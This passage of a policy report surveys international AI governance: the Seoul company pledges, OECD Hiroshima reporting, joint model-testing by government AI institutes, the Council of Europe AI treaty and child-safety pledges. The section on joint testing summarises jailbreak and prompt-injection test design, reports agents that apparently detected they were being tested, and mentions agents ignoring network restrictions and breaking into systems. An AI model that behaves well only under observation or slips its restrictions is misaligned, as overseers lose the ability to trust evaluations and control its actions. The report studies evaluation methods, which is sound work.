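Summit declarations are promises between governments, but companies decide whether to release frontier models. To influence these companies without passing laws, governments have persuaded them to sign pledges, asked them to publish reports on their safety practices, and set up public institutes to test their models. The pledges should lead to written safety policies, the reports should give answers that outsiders can read, and the tests should produce scores that other countries can reproduce.

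### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, G42 from the Middle East and Samsung from South Korea, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Three of the 20 are Chinese (MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI), although China's government signed neither of the Seoul texts.

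*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main promises. Companies promise to assess their models' risks throughout development, including before release. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and to decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches one. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company will publish a safety framework that explains these measures.

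Under the promise not to deploy, the company itself sets the threshold, runs the test and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Two developers could therefore tolerate very different levels of risk from biological weapons and both keep the pledge. Ministers agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds, which would have reduced that freedom, but governments have not produced any.

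### Did the companies keep the pledge?

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. In December 2025, more than 18 months after Seoul, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. If those two also count as failures, 12 of the 20 companies had kept the promise, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Mistral has since signed the Paris Call, which is also a promise of openness.

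A published framework can still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though the researchers accept that a young field may naturally do badly against industries with decades of practice. Their more serious complaint is that the wording is often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Companies have a reason to be vague, since it is easier to show that a company has broken a precise commitment.

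The frameworks also cover only part of the risk. A November 2025 update to the Safety Report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), found that they concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI. Many frameworks do not explain how a given capability would lead to harm. The update also cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. This ordering is worrying for frontier risk because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

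### The Hiroshima code of conduct and its reports

Unlike the Seoul pledge, the G7's Hiroshima Process has a standard form for reporting. The G7 began the process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In March 2024 it asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organisations apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire in mid-2024 and opened it to everyone in February 2025.

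CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the seven areas that the original questionnaire covered:

- how the organisation identifies risks
- information security
- transparency
- internal governance
- ways to show that content is authentic or AI-made
- research on AI safety
- work that advances human and global interests

Organisations submit their own written answers, and the OECD publishes them in full. The OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports. Organisations that take part may use a Hiroshima brand, but it does not certify compliance with the code.

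In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version. It is simpler, to attract small and medium-sized firms, and it covers newer technology such as AI agents. It also has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or only use AI, which previously all filled in the same form.

By the end of November 2026, the OECD's list contained 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, 16 of which reported in both years. One American entry in each year has no name and is probably Google's. Google had committed to the first round, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*.

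Many of the organisations on the list have little to do with frontier AI, such as a Korean preparatory school and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, but Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer are missing. The list also has no organisations from Africa or Latin America, and the only one from a lower-income country is Infosys, an Indian technology company. When the new version came out, the OECD named 55 organisations that had promised to use it, but only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral were among those without one.

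Readers can compare how two developers describe their security or their search for risks. They can also compare one company's answers over time, though this is harder now that the questions have changed. But the reports only describe practices, and a careless company with a good policy team could write much the same description as a careful one, so the reports do not show whether the practices work or whose model is more dangerous.

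The OECD told the UN that the first round had already improved coordination between teams inside companies and helped them measure themselves against international standards. Participants also reported benefits with clients and investors. This is plausible because a company's engineers and lawyers have to agree on an answer when they fill in a shared form. However, the participants reported these benefits themselves, and the evidence covers how they work rather than whether their models became safer.

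### The network of institutes and its change of name

Government testing assesses models independently of how companies describe themselves. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only lower-income member, and China is not a member.

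In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain also became the network's coordinator.

Politics probably contributed to the new name. The news site FedScoop describes a wider move away from the word "safety" under President Trump, whose administration had already removed it from the American institute's name. Britain had also renamed its institute. American officials wrote in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that they take part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian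 influence". Neither government has said that Washington asked for the new name, but the Trump administration could accept it, and the United States remained a member. The name also suits the work, since the joint exercises were mainly studies of how to test.

| Joint exercise | Models | Languages | What it tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | Maths, reading, performance across languages | US, UK, Singapore |
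| Multilingual, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Safeguards against five kinds of harm | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each |
| Agents, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Two, unnamed | 9 | Behaviour of agents with simulated tools | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| Agents, July 2025: cybersecurity | Two open-source models, unnamed | Not a test of languages | Hacking puzzles and the effect of test settings | UK, EU, Australia |

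### The pilot: one model, three scores

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) shows how easily testers can get different results from the same model. In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean staff gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the same set of school maths problems, and their results differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code and found that the gap came from how they extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%.

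The three institutes deliberately used different prompts on a reading test. The model scored 82.7 in the test run by the American institute, which had put more work into its prompts, and 73.3 in the British institute's test. If a law had set a limit of 80, whether the model exceeded it would have depended on which institute ran the test.

Only the Americans ran the multilingual test. Llama did better in English than in any other language tested, and much better than in Yoruba or Swahili. The test measured ability rather than safety, so the second exercise checked whether safeguards were also weaker in languages other than English.

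### Do safeguards work in other languages?

The second exercise began with about 700 English prompts. Some were requests for help with violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of privacy or theft of intellectual property, and others were attempts at jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes translated the prompts into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, and checked the translations with native speakers. Singapore then tested the two models with them. Another AI model judged whether each answer was safe and relevant, and people who knew the language reviewed the answers and made the final judgement.

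Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that on average 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Mandarin Chinese and Japanese also scored below English, so a shortage of training data cannot be the whole explanation. On privacy, English did worse than some other languages.

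Some results were much worse than the averages. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest overall, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili (Swahili) at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The two models also differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, depending on the kind of harm. For a Kenyan ministry choosing a chatbot, this gap is more useful to know than the average, because it shows that the choice of model can matter more than the language.

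Models also failed in ways that a single score does not capture. In Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay, Cantonese and Mandarin, they sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful information. Invented or meaningless answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. A model answered one Telugu question about a family in Yokohama by switching into English and discussing where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. Nonsense is fairly harmless when someone asks how to commit a crime, but it could harm a patient who needs medical advice.

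The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 19% of the answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, the judge accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, and missed the harmful part that followed. Without human reviewers, automated testing would have made some safeguards look better than they were.

Translating the tests was not enough to make them fair. Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of a T.S. Eliot poem, but the copyright had already expired in Canada.

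These figures come from a single run per language, with few reviewers, on models that were far from the frontier by late 2026. They are good evidence that safety in English does not guarantee safety in other languages, but they cannot show whether the gap has since narrowed. The network has not published a repeat of the tests on newer models.

### Agents that act

The third exercise shifted from testing models' answers to testing agents' actions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that the agents' actions could not cause harm outside the test. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests in which a file or web page contained a hostile instruction, or requests that a careless agent could carry out unsafely. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks,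 on subjects such as phishing and impersonation.

The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These rates are much lower than in the second exercise, but they do not measure danger alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some cases, could not finish one. These failures occurred in roughly 30% of harmless tasks in English. Agents did slightly better in English overall, but this advantage disappeared for one model and for some kinds of risk.

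AI judges were worse at evaluating agents than at evaluating chatbots. The better of two judges disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on automated scoring would therefore get its least reliable results for languages that developers already serve badly.

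The cybersecurity part used two existing sets of hacking puzzles, and the institutes changed one setting at a time to see what affected the score. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process hardly helped, and ten attempts per puzzle gave little more certainty than five. A small institute could use these findings to cut the cost of a test without losing much accuracy.

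### Who gets to run the tests

Ten governments belong to the network, but fewer have run a model in its three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's role in them. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya's role grew from reviewing Kiswahili answers to designing tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools.

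Adan and colleagues call this a control gap, meaning that an institute can contribute languages and ideas but cannot decide what counts as harm or repeat the test when a new model comes out. Canada was in a similar position, so money is not the only cause. The published records do not show whether either country wanted a bigger role, so the division may partly have been a sensible way to share the work. Kenya would still depend on others if it needed to check a new model quickly. Its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no computing power of its own.

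Some useful tests can be done on much smaller budgets. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, ran one study of speech recognition with about 20 hours of grant-funded time on advanced chips. The paper that describes this study covers 12 African projects and documents none that had access to a model before its release or to the inner workings of a proprietary one. More chips would not provide that access, because only the developer can grant it.

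### What developers can still refuse

Governments have tested some models before release. In November 2024 the American and British institutes shared results from parallel tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards and its biological, cyber and software abilities, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The named models in the network's joint exercises were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release.

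The United States continued to rely on voluntary access even after the break-ins of summer 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that in August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. A company that expects an embarrassing result can decline testing, or offer a version of the model that behaves better than the one it uses internally.

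In September several company heads called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. More than 100 researchers and others replied with conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and explain what access they had. They say no frontier company should own an evaluator, have other significant business with it or make its payment depend on its findings. They also want evaluators to examine a company's training and oversight practices, not just its models. These conditions are reasonable and would make it much harder for a company that accepted them to choose what outsiders see, but each company still decides whether to accept them.

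Even full access does not guarantee a valid test, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent appeared to detect that its surroundings were simulated. One agent created a false identity as instructed and then described the task as an exercise. Unrealistic tools revealed some of the tests, so more realistic ones would help. The problem could get worse as models improve, since a model that behaves well only under observation would pass a test designed to detect its bad behaviour.

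A bad test result also has no automatic consequence. The joint exercises had no pass mark, and the network cannot order a developer to fix or withdraw a model. The Seoul pledge includes a promise to stop, but each company interprets that promise for itself. Outside the EU and a few other places with binding rules, a developer can still release a model after an alarming score.

### The case for voluntary methods

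Supporters can answer that this approach has produced shared methods much faster than a treaty could have. The network completed three exercises in about eight months, correcting mistakes from each one in the next. After the second, for example, the institutes added another AI judge and kept the AI judges' verdicts off the main sheet used by human reviewers, to avoid influencing the reviewers. Diplomats could not easily write that kind of detail into a treaty.

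Voluntary membership also kept the United States involved. It took no part in the third exercise but stayed in the network, hosted the other members in December 2025 and helped them agree on basic principles for evaluation, including that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's best performance and keep records. Canada's institute separately argued that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard.

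The claim about speed is strong for 2024 and 2025 but weaker since then. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025. Since that month, agents have become far more capable and have broken into real systems. Written guidance is useful, but a government cannot use it to determine whether this year's models are safe in Kiswahili.

Voluntary work can also prepare the way for law. Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly builds company frameworks into its reporting requirements. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, want the UN to develop a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code. They also want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. Such a rule would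 be fair only if institutes in different countries got the same score for the same model. The network has worked on this problem more than any other. Governments would still have to choose the threshold and make companies obey it.

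## Everyday harms: ethics recommendations, child protection and a human rights treaty

Governments have addressed everyday AI harms in two sets of ethical recommendations, a human rights treaty that is not yet in force and, in 2026, new promises about children. An AI safety institute would have little reason to test the software in a benefits office, for example. Such software is often too simple to count as general-purpose AI, and the harm it does depends on the office's rules and staff as much as on the code.

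A scandal in the Netherlands shows the kind of harm these instruments have to address. In the 2010s the tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out suspicious claims for childcare benefit, and a claimant's lack of Dutch citizenship could raise the risk score. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims without knowing what had raised their scores. Over the years the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, not all of them because of the model, and often demanded that they repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

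The table shows what would apply if a ministry wanted to introduce a similar system today.

| Instrument | The ministry | The software supplier | A parent who loses the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles | Should be fair, open and accountable | Should meet the same standards | Should get enough information to challenge the result |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Should assess the ethical impact and leave decisions that are hard to reverse to a person | Should follow national policy based on the Recommendation | Should get an explanation and a chance to ask for a review |
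| Council of Europe treaty, once in force | Must assess, document and reduce risks to rights | Same duties if it acts for the ministry; otherwise the state decides | Must have a way to complain and the information to do so |

### The OECD Principles

The 2019 OECD Recommendation contains five principles for organisations that develop or use AI, and five pieces of advice for governments on subjects such as research, skills and international cooperation. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights, fairness and privacy; transparency; security and safety; and accountability. Under the transparency principle, people should get enough information to challenge a result that harms them, which the Dutch parents often could not do. But the principle sets no deadline for an answer and gives nobody a right to compensation.

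The Principles had 47 adherents, including the EU, when the OECD revised them in 2024. The OECD follows up mainly by collecting information and giving advice. Its submission to the UN's Global Dialogue describes a database of more than 2,200 AI policy initiatives from over 88 jurisdictions and organisations, a catalogue of more than 1,000 tools and practices for safer AI, and guidance for companies on finding and handling risks, including risks to human rights. The OECD is also preparing a policy toolkit with countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America that will help governments gauge how closely their policies match the Principles.

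This work helps a ministry writing its first AI policy see what others have tried. It would not have exposed the Dutch model, because a government can have an excellent AI strategy in the database while one of its agencies scores parents by citizenship.

### UNESCO's Recommendation and its Readiness Assessment

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation is more specific and has the support of far more countries. It sets out four values, ten principles and 11 policy areas, including gender, education and health. UNESCO's members agreed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or to rate people on their general behaviour, known as social scoring. A model that rates parents partly by citizenship is uncomfortably close to social scoring, though a ministry could answer that the model rates claims, not people.

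Members report on their progress every four years. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 but is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

The main follow-up tool is the Readiness Assessment, which examines whether a country has the laws, skills and institutions to apply the Recommendation. It works in four steps:

1. A government that wants an assessment sets up a national team with UNESCO.
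2. An independent expert or research group answers a long questionnaire on the country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure.
3. The team discusses the findings with officials, companies, researchers and civil society.
4. UNESCO publishes a country report with recommendations, which the government is free to ignore.

About 70 countries had started or finished an assessment by 2025. Chile finished first, and its report found an urgent need to update its data protection and cybersecurity laws. In May 2024 the government revised its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress, and a new data protection law followed later that year. UNESCO presents Chile as a success, and the AI policy does draw on UNESCO's work. The data protection law is a weaker example of UNESCO's influence, because Congress had been debating it since 2017.

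The assessment examines a country and does not test any AI system. It could reveal that the country has no authority that handles complaints from wrongly accused parents, which is valuable to know before the first scandal, but someone else would still have to find the biased model.

### What the Council of Europe treaty requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, went further and wrote a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. A framework convention sets general duties, and each state then writes the detailed rules into its own law.

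The duties in the Council of Europe (2024) treaty cover the whole life of an AI system. Before the ministry switches on its fraud model, the state must have measures for identifying and reducing risks to rights. Where appropriate, these include testing the system and considering the views of the people it may affect. The effort should match the severity and probability of the harm, so a program that sorts office mail needs much less scrutiny than one that flags people for suspected fraud. Once the system is running, officials must monitor it, document the risks and reassess them.

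A parent who loses the benefit must have enough information to contest the decision and an effective way to complain to an authority. The state must also ensure that its use of AI respects equality and the prohibition of discrimination, and consider whether to place a moratorium or ban on some uses.

These duties address much of what went wrong in the Netherlands, but the treaty's wording weakens many of them. States need only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine, and only "as appropriate for the context". They must provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations already require them. A government could use the treaty to overhaul its welfare agencies, but it could also comply on paper with modest changes.

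Individuals may not be able to rely on the treaty directly. According to *No Swiss AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Bär & Karrer, the treaty will not bind private parties in Switzerland or give them legal claims until the country changes its own laws. States also supervise one another only lightly. Each party must report within two years of joining and periodically after that. A Conference of the Parties can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine anyone.

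### Companies and national security

Public authorities and private contractors acting for them must comply with the whole treaty. For all other companies, a state must address the risks either by applying the treaty's duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links this split between public and private users to the circumstances in which states negotiated the treaty.

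The three declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* make different choices. Norway will apply the treaty's duties to companies in full, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take other measures, which it does not specify. If a bank used the Dutch model to refuse loans, its customers in Norway would have the treaty's protections, while those in Ukraine would have whatever protections their government considered appropriate. A state can change its declaration at any time.

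*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, warns that unclear duties make the law less predictable, which is more serious when private firms develop and use so much of the technology. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, wanted all member states to recognise when they ratify the treaty that it applies fully to companies. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Assembly also wanted to limit states' freedom to set the treaty aside on national security grounds.

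That freedom is wide, because a state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, and national defence is outside the treaty altogether. Opinio Juris calls this a "blanket exemption". The European Commission (2025) stresses that national security activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

The condition is real but hard to check. States must report what they do about public authorities and companies under the treaty's main clauses, but those clauses do not cover a security agency's exempt systems. Each state will also judge for itself, at least at first, what counts as security. No state could plausibly describe childcare benefit as security, but it could more easily reclassify a program that screens asylum seekers or searches welfare records for signs of extremism. The people affected by such a program have few means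 of finding out.

Another exemption covers research on systems that are not yet available for use, which would include most work on unreleased frontier models. But the exemption does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights. A test in which agents break into other people's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, might well meet that condition, so the treaty may have some bearing on frontier risk.

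### How to assess a risk to rights

The treaty requires risk assessments but leaves the method to each state. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers an optional method that public bodies and companies can use to assess how AI affects rights, democracy and the rule of law. It grew out of a proposal by Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

The ministry would first describe what its model is for and whom it could affect, and ask whether AI is a suitable solution. It would then look for warning signs in the field where the system will be used, its design and the way staff will work with it. In the Dutch case, these would have included a risk of discrimination against foreigners, the use of citizenship as an input, and officials who could not see the reasons for a score. This first analysis determines how thorough the rest of the process needs to be.

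Next, the ministry would consult people whom mistakes might harm, such as parents with foreign passports. It would then rate each possible harm by its probability and severity. Severity depends on how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and for how long, and whether anyone can reverse it. A false accusation of fraud is severe by all three measures, and a refund can't undo the years a family spent in debt.

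Finally, the ministry would plan how to reduce the risks, provide remedies and review the system regularly. For a biased recruitment system, Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool* gives two examples of such measures, adjusting the algorithm and adding human controls. The Dutch case suggests caution about human controls, since officials did review the high-scoring claims, and a reviewer who sees only a score has little basis for overruling it.

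The method's questions are good, and an honest team would probably have stopped the Dutch model at the first stage. But the ministry that wants the system may also answer the questions, and it can reorder the parts or use only some of them. The supporting materials are also incomplete. The Council's ministers approved the general method in February 2025 and the first detailed resources a year later, but guidance on who is responsible for what was still to come when the Council printed the handbook in April 2026.

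### One ratification in two years

The treaty had 21 signatories by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Signing shows that a government intends to join, but the treaty's duties bind it only once it has ratified and the treaty is in force. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It then enters into force after at least three months. The EU is not a member state, so three member states and one other signatory still have to ratify. If they all did so on 15 December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

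Fifteen of the Council's 46 member states have signed the treaty for themselves. Another 27 belong to the EU, which has joined on matters within its powers. The remaining four, Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye, have not signed. The other signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, all from outside the Council. No African country has signed, so the treaty is far from a global standard.

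Switzerland shows why ratification is slow. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the treaty and signed it the following month. According to Swiss OFCOM's *Artificial intelligence*, officials are drafting a law on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, and will consult the public on it in spring 2027. Parliament must then vote. The delay is partly a good sign, because Switzerland is changing its law before the treaty becomes binding on it.

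The EU ratified the treaty faster because it already had the AI Act. But Tanner and colleagues report that in 2026 it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Those duties cover software that public authorities use to decide on benefits. The EU, the only party to have ratified, will therefore not apply its most relevant rules to a new Dutch benefits system for another year, although data protection and equality law already apply.

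### What governments agreed on children in 2026

Governments moved faster on children. At their summit in Évian in June 2026, the G7 leaders adopted a call for a safer digital space for minors. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders want companies to build safety into products from the start and to make AI suitable for the user's age, for example by changing how a chatbot talks to a child. The leaders also promised coordinated measures against sexual images of children made with AI, and want to replace isolated national rules with a common framework among advanced economies.

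Three weeks later, Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge when he opened the Global Dialogue in Geneva. A pledge would not be legally binding, but it could reach the many countries that had no say in the G7's text. United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026) summarizes the mood there with the line "No child should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI." The UN's scientific panel also plans a brief on child safety.

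The common framework the G7 wants could strengthen or weaken child protection. Companies would find it easier to build one set of protections for many markets, and children in small countries might get safeguards that their governments could not have negotiated alone. But seven governments and the EU tend to agree on the least that all of them can accept. If one country then wanted stricter rules, its partners and the companies could cite the common standard as a reason not to adopt them.

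The treaty adds little on child protection. Its parties must "take due account" of children's specific needs and vulnerabilities, in line with laws and obligations they already have.

### Why child safety attracts agreement

Much of the law on child safety already exists. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and most countries already ban sexual images of children, so a promise to act against AI-made versions extends a rule that hardly anyone disputes. Governments agree much less about discrimination. They differ over which groups deserve protection and whether unequal results are enough to prove unfair treatment.

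Governments also have to change less themselves to protect children online, because those measures mostly restrict companies and criminals. A rule against biased welfare software restricts the ministries of the governments that sign it, and may oblige them to compensate people they have wrongly accused. Politicians can expect more public support on children too. Few voters follow the design of a benefits system until it goes wrong, whereas the 2025 message-testing study found that children and jobs were the themes with the most potential to mobilise people.

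Agreement is much weaker beyond the worst abuses. Reliable age checks may require adults to prove their identity, which worries people who care about privacy. Keeping children away from AI also has drawbacks, because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that, with proper safeguards, AI could strengthen their rights to information, education and expression. The panel is concerned that conversational AI toys may displace the human contact young children need. Governments have little experience regulating such toys and little settled evidence to guide them.

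A focus on children can also leave out most of the victims. Children appeared in less than 1% of the sexualised Grok images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found in its sample. A rule limited to images of children would have missed the other 99%, even though the same tool produced them. The Dutch scandal hurt many children, because the benefit paid for their care and their parents fell into debt. But it is rarely treated as a child safety case, because the accused were adults and the cause was discrimination.

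### Do these instruments change practice?

The UN panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and judged that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". Some have no means of measurement, and others measure only inputs, such as money spent, training courses held or new offices opened. The panel warns that governance may become symbolic as a result, and it plans a separate brief on which instruments work.

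Counting inputs such as staff training doesn't show whether harm has fallen. Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 honest claims from citizens and 10,000 from foreigners, and wrongly flags 100 of the citizens (1%) and 300 of the foreigners (3%). Its overall error rate is 2%, which may look acceptable in an annual report. If the office then adopts an ethics code, trains its staff and appoints an oversight officer, every input measure will improve, but none will show whether the office is wrongly flagging fewer foreigners.

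The panel adds that evaluations should cover the whole system in use, including its tools, surroundings and users, because a test of the model alone misses what happens in the office. Most of these texts mention "human oversight", but the panel notes that nobody has turned it into a requirement that an inspector can measure. As the texts are worded, an official who approves 200 flagged claims in a morning counts as human oversight.

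There is better evidence that the instruments influence laws. The treaty and the EU's AI Act both define an AI system in nearly the same words as the revised OECD Recommendation. Chile revised its policy after UNESCO's assessment, and Switzerland is drafting a law to ratify the treaty. A shared definition saves countries from inventing their own, but all of these effects are changes to documents. The treaty is too new to have affected many benefits decisions, but the OECD Principles are seven years old and UNESCO's Recommendation is five, which is long enough for somebody to have compared wrongful decisions before and after they were adopted.

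In the Netherlands, older and more specific law had the clearest effect. The data protection authority investigated the tax authority and in 2021 fined it €2.75 million for handling data on nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. The regulator had a legal rule to enforce and the power to inspect the agency's files and impose a penalty. Even so, the fine came years after the harm began. This is only one case, but it suggests that ethical principles have the most effect when they lead a country to create or strengthen such a regulator.

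### Uneven rights or flexible norms

Five civil society coalitions, including the Global South Alliance and the Global Digital Rights Coalition, think governments are leaving too much optional. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published after the Geneva Dialogue, they found that human rights came up unevenly across the Dialogue's themes and that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part in the event. They want governments to treat AI as a matter of fundamental rights, not only of development.

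Several of their demands would affect a parent accused by a benefits office. They call for mandatory human rights impact assessments, limits on how much worse a system may perform for one group than another in courts, hospitals and social protection, a responsible person in every decision process, and clear deadlines for remedies. Such a limit would expose the gap between 1% and 3% in the invented example. They also regard sexual deepfakes of adult women as safety failures in their own right and want outright bans on practices such as social scoring and biometric mass surveillance.

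Governments reply that rules have to fit different legal systems. Under the treaty, each state applies the principles "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system". Some countries work through one general law, while others, such as Switzerland, prefer to amend the rules for each sector. According to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), Swiss officials are also considering industry pledges, ethics codes and standards. The OECD likewise offers "non-prescriptive guidance" that countries can adapt to their capacities and priorities. A detailed duty to audit every public algorithm would achieve little in a country without qualified auditors. Even the Parliamentary Assembly, which wanted a stronger treaty, accepted that such diverse legal and political traditions would produce general and abstract provisions.

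Flexible terms also help bring in countries that would reject stricter ones. The United States and Japan signed the human rights treaty, which lets each country decide how to deal with companies, and they might not have signed a stricter one. Neither had ratified it by October 2026, so the benefit has been limited so far.

The governments' argument is convincing about methods but much less so about results, because a wrongly accused parent is in the same position under any legal tradition. States could remain free to choose between general laws, sector rules and voluntary codes, and still publish how often their systems make mistakes and against whom. The treaty allows for this, because the Conference of the Parties will decide the format of national reports. The Conference could ask each government for error rates by group for the systems that decide on benefits, though it cannot ask for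 anything until four more signatories ratify the treaty.

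## Reporting AI incidents across borders

Error rates would show how often a benefits system fails in ordinary use. Governments also need to hear about individual failures, especially those that could recur in another country. Incident reporting is useful for both frontier and everyday risks, because a report can describe what happened before anyone decides which kind of risk it was. For example, a developer that learns a rival's agents ignored a network restriction can check its own restrictions, and a health ministry that learns a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose in Hausa can test the same chatbot in Yoruba.

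A report is useful only if someone detects the event, recognises it as an AI incident, and tells a body that can act. That body must then warn others at risk, and they must respond. In the Grok case, detection was easy and the delay came at the end, in enforcement. The Hausa case would probably fail at the start, because the parent may blame the illness, the clinic may record a poisoning, and perhaps nobody would mention the chatbot. When an AI agent intrudes into a system, the victim can see the intrusion without knowing that an AI is responsible, while the developer may know which agents are running but not which systems they have reached.

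### What counts as an incident

The OECD published definitions in 2024 that other bodies can adopt:

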